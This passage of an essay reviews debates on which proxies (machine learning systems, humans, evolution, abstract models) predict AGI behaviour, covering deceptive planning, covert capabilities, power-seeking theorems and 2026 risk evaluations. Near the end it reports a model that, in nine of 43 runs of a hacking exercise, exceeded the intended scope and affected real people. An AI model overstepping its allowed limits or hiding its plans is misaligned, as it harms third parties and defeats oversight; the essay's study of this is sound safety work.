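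One commenter cared less about scaling down, because you can measure whether a component is well above the level it needs. They were also ambivalent about relative scale. Their training scheme probably needed an assumption like "the model after one more training update isn't much better than the model before it", which they expected to hold. Someone replied that this may not be enough when the two sides of a contest have different jobs. A model might improve at inventing deceptive plans faster than at spotting them, even though each update changes it only slightly. The commenter agreed that these were the interesting cases.

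Of the three, scaling up is the strongest argument for theory. Researchers can already test a weak component or compare a suggester with a checker, but they can't test an AI stronger than any they have.

### What the critics of 2018 said

A reader of "Optimization Amplifies" thought the opening puzzle supported the opposite conclusion. If no such number exists, a superintelligence can't change that, and betting the human race on its nonexistence looks better than most bets on AI. Perhaps some bets about alignment are equally good.

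Perhaps they are, but relying on that would take an argument as strong as the scientist's. The scientist's calculation allows for an unlimited search. It multiplies the chance that one candidate works by the number of candidates, and the result stays tiny because the chance falls faster than the number of candidates grows. If someone could show the same for an AI's harmful plans, they wouldn't need to worry about how hard the AI searched. Observing a thousand harmless plans in a row wouldn't show this, because a sample that small would probably miss a harmful plan that occurs once in a billion.

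Another commenter accepted that optimization can make strange cases matter, but only if they are the best solutions, or if an algorithm that ignores them can be exploited. Whether either is true depends on the problem. This seems right, and it's the most important qualification to Garrabrant's argument. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is harmful and an AI picks the highest-scoring of a million. If harm is unrelated to the score, the chosen plan is harmful one time in 10,000, the same as if the AI had picked at random. Suppose instead that scores follow a bell curve and that harmful plans score three standard deviations higher on average. Then the chosen plan is harmful about 90% of the time. You need to know something about the actual plans to tell which case you are in, and experiments may be the best way to find out.

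Readers also argued about whether mathematics was the right model. One thought Garrabrant was describing the "security mindset", the habit of assuming that someone will look for any weakness in a design. Another disagreed, saying that practical security is about the difference between 99.99% and a number extremely close to 100%, and that almost nobody can prove a useful system is secure. This reader said that security is mostly a matter of physics and economics, and that proofs are fragile because one that is almost correct is of little use.

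A defender answered that the point was to give developers a basic understanding of how such systems work, not to certify a finished product. You can't use orbital mechanics to prove that every part of a rocket will work, but you would have a hard time reaching orbit without it. The defender also quoted Soares, who compared early mistakes in AI design to a choice that the makers of the C programming language made in the early 1970s about how to mark the end of a piece of text. The choice looked minor but was still causing security holes decades later.

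The critic replied that rocket engineers have a physicist's understanding, which includes knowing what to leave out. They can ignore gravitational waves, whereas a mathematician who studies curves can't ignore odd ones such as the Weierstrass function, which is continuous everywhere but has no slope anywhere. Garrabrant's own comparison with steam engines and rockets suggests that he wanted something closer to the physicist's understanding than his contrast between 99.99% and 100% implies.

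Someone else thought that mathematics is mainly about finding good definitions, with proofs coming second. This better describes much of what MIRI was doing. "Embedded Agency", for example, is largely about what is wrong with the usual definition of an agent.

One reader raised the further worry that if 100 of the best minds needed 100 years to work through all the proofs, somebody would build AGI long before they finished. AI agents have since made proofs much quicker to write and check, but people still need to find definitions that fit the systems they are building.

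Rohin Shah, who covered the post in his *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed that the argument holds for a superintelligence far smarter than humans. But he noted that humans are fairly good at keeping one another in check without deeply understanding what drives people, even though they often optimize against each other. He suggested that people could perhaps preserve this situation step by step as AI systems become more powerful.

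The reply was that software already needs the same kind of care to withstand human attackers, and that the main difference with a superintelligence is that failures would do far more harm. Shah agreed for a superintelligence that optimizes a single measure of value, but he had an intuition, which he couldn't yet explain, that the systems people deploy won't be like that.

The answer doesn't fully address his suggestion. People keep each other in check partly because no one person is vastly more capable than everyone else, and because police forces and courts can usually outmatch an individual. For the same to hold with AI, each generation of systems would have to be able to check the next, which assumes that the next isn't vastly more capable. Researchers can test part of this by measuring how often today's systems catch the mistakes and tricks of slightly stronger ones, but they can't measure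 in advance whether the next step in capability will be as small as the last.

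## How have later writers and later evidence treated the comparison?

In January 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, independently arrived at much the same list as Garrabrant. In a post on forecasting future AI systems, he proposed three "anchors", classes of familiar things that are broadly like future machine learning systems and can help people predict them. When a reader linked *Sources of intuitions and data on AGI* under the post, Steinhardt replied that it "makes very similar points" and noted that it was four years old.

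Steinhardt wanted several anchors because he didn't trust trend lines. As machine learning systems grow, they often acquire abilities that nobody designed, which he calls emergent. GPT-3, for example, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although it had been trained only to predict text. Someone who extended the curves from smaller models could easily have missed this. Garrabrant had warned that a superintelligent system might differ in kind from the systems of 2018, and Steinhardt could point to such differences between existing systems.

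| Garrabrant's proxy | Closest match in Steinhardt's scheme | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning systems | Current ML anchor | Steinhardt stresses that it misses emergent abilities |
| Humans | Human anchor | Steinhardt uses it to list what AI can't do yet, Garrabrant to find loopholes and set lower bounds |
| Groups | Complex systems, a further anchor he mentions briefly | Steinhardt is keen to understand them better, Garrabrant ranks groups last |
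| Abstract models | Optimization anchor | Steinhardt relies on thought experiments, Garrabrant on proofs |

Garrabrant and Steinhardt disagree most about groups. Steinhardt's complex systems include brains, organisations, economies and ecosystems, and he thought researchers had neglected them. In a comment he explained that humans are a reference class with a single data point, while complex systems provide many. He was asking how new behaviour appears as a system grows, and an ecosystem may be a good model for that. It's a poor model of how an agent behaves, because an ecosystem doesn't pursue anything.

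Using the optimization anchor means asking what a perfect optimizer would do. Steinhardt credits this approach with predicting that language models would repeat popular falsehoods, since learning to produce likely text doesn't in itself favor the truth. The success is modest, because the prediction also depends on knowing that people often write these falsehoods down, but it shows that this kind of reasoning can lead to correct conclusions about a real system.

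He also proposed a thought experiment about a digital assistant that works for months and learns mostly from what it encounters on the job. Its behaviour would then depend less on its original training and more on whatever drives it happened to have. The change could be sudden, because this kind of learning is much faster than training.

Steinhardt thought that thought experiments were better at finding problems like this than at solving them. Early ones imagined a single AI far more powerful than any other technology, whereas he expected many systems with a continuous range of abilities. Later ones rely on neat concepts such as "goal" that may not correspond to anything neat in a neural network. Treating a network as an ideal optimizer also ignores facts he thought a solution would need: networks often generalise in natural ways, researchers can look inside them, and training changes them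 smoothly. He thought people who relied on the optimization anchor were too pessimistic as a result. Garrabrant had said only that lessons from abstract models might be hard to apply.

Other writers have since argued about what each proxy is worth without responding to Garrabrant's post.

### Does present-day AI tell us about AGI?

In 2023 Thane Ruthenis argued on the Alignment Forum that current AIs provide nearly no data relevant to aligning AGI. Some researchers had become more optimistic after studying large language models. Ruthenis accepted their findings, and thought that such models would pose no risk of human extinction at any size if companies kept training them in the same way. But he said the older worries were about a different kind of system, one that models the world, searches for actions that achieve its goals, and can hide its plans.

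His evidence that such systems are possible comes from people, who can plot and deceive, do so better when they are more intelligent, and have often fought bitterly over small differences in values. In Garrabrant's terms, he discards machine learning as a proxy for AGI and relies heavily on humans.

Ruthenis also described how a careful researcher might go wrong. The researcher correctly concludes that today's systems are safe because their design limits them. Later they find a small change that removes the limit, see that the new system performs well, and scale it up while still believing it is safe. AI companies are trying to build AGI, so they are looking for the changes that would make the old conclusion false.

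One commenter replied that AI might take over human research without being able to scheme in secret. A language model writes its text piece by piece, and a single pass through the network may be too short for complicated planning, so the model would have to plan in written reasoning that people can read. The commenter gave only about a 15% chance that AI would automate research while it still had this limitation. They also expected to learn a lot from experiments in which researchers deliberately give a model a dangerous trait and study it. Ruthenis conceded that his title might be too strong. He mostly stood by a narrower claim, that today's models may lack something central to how an AGI would think, so an AGI wouldn't necessarily share their limitations.

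A proponent of shard theory, which describes trained minds as bundles of habits that different situations activate, objected to using humans as evidence about AGI. The critic argued that one could just as well generalise from the fact that people mostly care about one another and haven't destroyed the world. An analogy is only good, on this view, if the same mechanism produces the result in both cases, and nobody had shown that future AIs would have the mechanism that makes some people dangerous. Ruthenis replied that with stakes this high, the burden of proof lies with those who say AGI will lack the threatening traits. The critic thought that standard was too demanding, but put the chance of a huge catastrophe at 5–15%.

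Another commenter rejected the sharp line between AGI and everything else, and asked how much dangerous goal-directedness a system needs to reach a given level of ability. People can control language models far better than they can control animals, though it might have turned out that anything as useful as a language model had to be as goal-directed as a chimpanzee. This is probably the best of the replies because it makes every generation of AI a source of evidence, though the relationship between goal-directedness and ability could still change at higher levels of ability.

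Ruthenis had also predicted that language models and similar systems wouldn't make outstanding discoveries on their own. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous conjecture about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. If the system that produced it is a language model in Ruthenis's sense, such models can do much more than he expected. He could answer that it is no longer a mere language model, since he had allowed that modified ones might escape the usual limits. But it would then be closer to the kind of system he was worried about, which would make experiments on it more relevant. In both cases, the claim that there is "nearly no data" is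 harder to defend now than it was in 2023.

Relevant data isn't necessarily reassuring. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of its own models. The first claim in its argument about misalignment is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, as a security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

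METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and drew only on the internal version of the report.

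This is very close to the situation Garrabrant warned about, in which a system looks safe because it lacks some ability. METR said so openly, which makes a false sense of security less likely. But the reassurance holds only while the system lacks that ability, and evaluators are having trouble determining the limits of what models can do. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the trend from earlier models.

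Steinhardt distrusted this kind of extrapolation. Anthropic acknowledges the problem, listing as a limitation the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies will change suddenly with scale. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research.

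### Do humans and evolution tell us what an AGI would want?

Steinhardt had cautioned that using humans as an anchor tempts people to anthropomorphize. One reader called the fear of anthropomorphizing AI a ridiculous blind spot. They argued that an AGI is by definition an artificial system that thinks, and that humans are the only other systems that think. They added that people who expected AI to resemble humans had correctly predicted that brain-like networks would succeed and that AI would need long training.

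Steinhardt answered that intuitions about people already shape how everyone thinks about intelligent agents, so we probably give those intuitions too much weight by default. Another commenter pointed out that changing a picture too slightly for a person to see can make an image-recognition network confidently wrong, which suggests that the network processes the picture very differently from a person. The first reader cited an experiment in which people could guess better than chance how networks would label such pictures, and expected the gap to shrink as networks became more like brains.

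The argument then turned to motives. The first reader thought the main human drives are curiosity and a desire to keep one's options open, which any capable learner would need. If so, humans are quite a good guide to what an AGI would want, including power. The opposing commenter thought vengefulness, a sense of fairness and affection come from specific circuits that evolved for life in small groups. An AI that designs solar cells wouldn't need any of them, and people vary greatly in these drives without being less able. On this view, an AGI could easily be as capable as a person but lack the motives that make most people tolerable to others.

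Steven Byrnes, in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, examines the same disagreement with Cannell, a writer on neuroscience and AI. Cannell thinks a child learns to seek status because it helps to influence parents and other people, while Byrnes thinks the genome supplies a drive for it. They were closer on how complicated the innate part is. Byrnes suggested that fully describing what a human brain finds rewarding would take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, and Cannell said this sounded reasonable. If so, nobody should expect an AI to end up finding all the same things rewarding by accident. Even people who think human motives are a promising model for AI would have to work out which motives to copy, since many people have goals that nobody would want in an AGI.

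Some alignment researchers expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly grow and its good behaviour doesn't keep up. As with optimization daemons, the usual precedent is evolution. Human abilities grew rapidly, and people now use contraception even though evolution selected their ancestors for reproducing.

Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that the precedent doesn't apply. Natural selection acts on genes, which set up a brain's learning process and basic drives. The brain learns the rest itself, and before culture almost all of that learning was lost when the person died. If a brain makes one small adjustment every second, it makes about 600 million in twenty years, while selection makes roughly one per generation. Once people could pass on what they had learned, this fast learning began to accumulate. Pope said AI development has no comparable waste to eliminate, because developers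 train the network directly and already pass knowledge from one system to the next.

Byrnes has replied that the comparison still works if you match the stages differently. An AI that goes on learning on its own after training, inventing ideas and building on them, would be in the position of humans after culture began. Its developers would have shaped its motives for circumstances it was no longer in. Byrnes granted that this problem would disappear if AIs always shared their supervisors' concepts, powers and ways of thinking and people kept correcting them, but he called that assumption dubious.

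This reply casts doubt on whether AI will keep being trained the way Pope describes, but not on most of his account of human history. Steinhardt's assistant that learns on the job is an example of how training could change. Researchers can investigate this directly by letting AI systems learn for long periods and checking whether their behaviour drifts, so evolution is now more useful for suggesting the experiment than for predicting its result.

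Garrabrant took a lower bound on AGI's persuasiveness from humans playing the AI box games, but existing AI now gives a higher one, as it also does in parts of mathematics. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Comparing AI with humans is still useful where humans do better. On an open-ended research task, METR saw Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. A good researcher who chooses better shows that AI has room to improve, though not how soon it will.

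### Do abstract models predict what real systems do?

The clearest test case is power-seeking. Alexander Turner and colleagues published a theorem in 2021 about when ideal agents tend to seek power, and a toy example gives the idea. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If you assign each outcome a random value in the same way, each of the four is equally likely to be the best. Staying on is therefore the right choice for three-quarters of possible goals. In general, if staying on gives access to *n* outcomes, the share is

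$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

With 999 outcomes, it is 99.9%, which makes staying on a convergent instrumental goal.

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines what several such theorems imply about whether AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. The toy example shows two gaps in the argument from such theorems to that threat. Its goals are random, whereas developers train AI towards particular behaviour. If they successfully train it to value shutting down when asked, the fraction is irrelevant. The example also describes the best possible choice, which a trained network may not make.

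Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expressed a broader doubt in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026. He takes the danger from misaligned AI seriously, but he thinks people who regard power-seeking as inevitable have mistaken a loose argument about incentives for a proof. In his view, the argument assumes that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas real models are psychologically messier and pick up many humanlike personas, or characters, from their training text. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

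The usual reply is that the theory was always about far more capable agents. Ruthenis made essentially this point in 2023, arguing that if today's models don't plan and pursue goals in the way the theory assumes, their good behaviour can't refute it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his response *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought Amodei's essay was good in many respects and a mild reason to think better of Anthropic, but he also saw problems with it.

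The reply is sound within its limits, but if models are too weak for their good behavior to count against the theory, their bad behavior doesn't support it either. People who want to use both kinds of evidence need a prediction about degree, for instance that AI will seek power more often as it gets better at long-term planning, other things being equal. Evaluators could check that by comparing successive generations of models.

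Amodei's alternative also has difficulties. It relies largely on the human proxy, since it explains a model's behaviour by the human characters the model has learned to imitate. In August 2026, Marginal Revolution's *Anthropomorphizing AI?* quoted a warning that the selection of personas is "clearly far less clean than many people thought earlier this year". A normally helpful model can become deeply misaligned in certain domains, so its pleasant character in ordinary conversation isn't strong evidence of how it will act elsewhere.

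An incident that summer shows how hard it is to connect a real case to the theory. In a hacking exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute had Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

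Someone who believes the theory could say the models overstepped to gain extra means of achieving their goals, but they may also have misunderstood where the exercise ended, or their training may have rewarded persistence. The count of nine in 43 doesn't show which explanation is right, because every run used the same kind of task. To test the theory, researchers would have to give models many different goals, state the limits clearly, and vary whether crossing them helped. If models crossed the limits mainly when it helped, and stronger models did so more often, the theorists would have correctly predicted how real systems behave.
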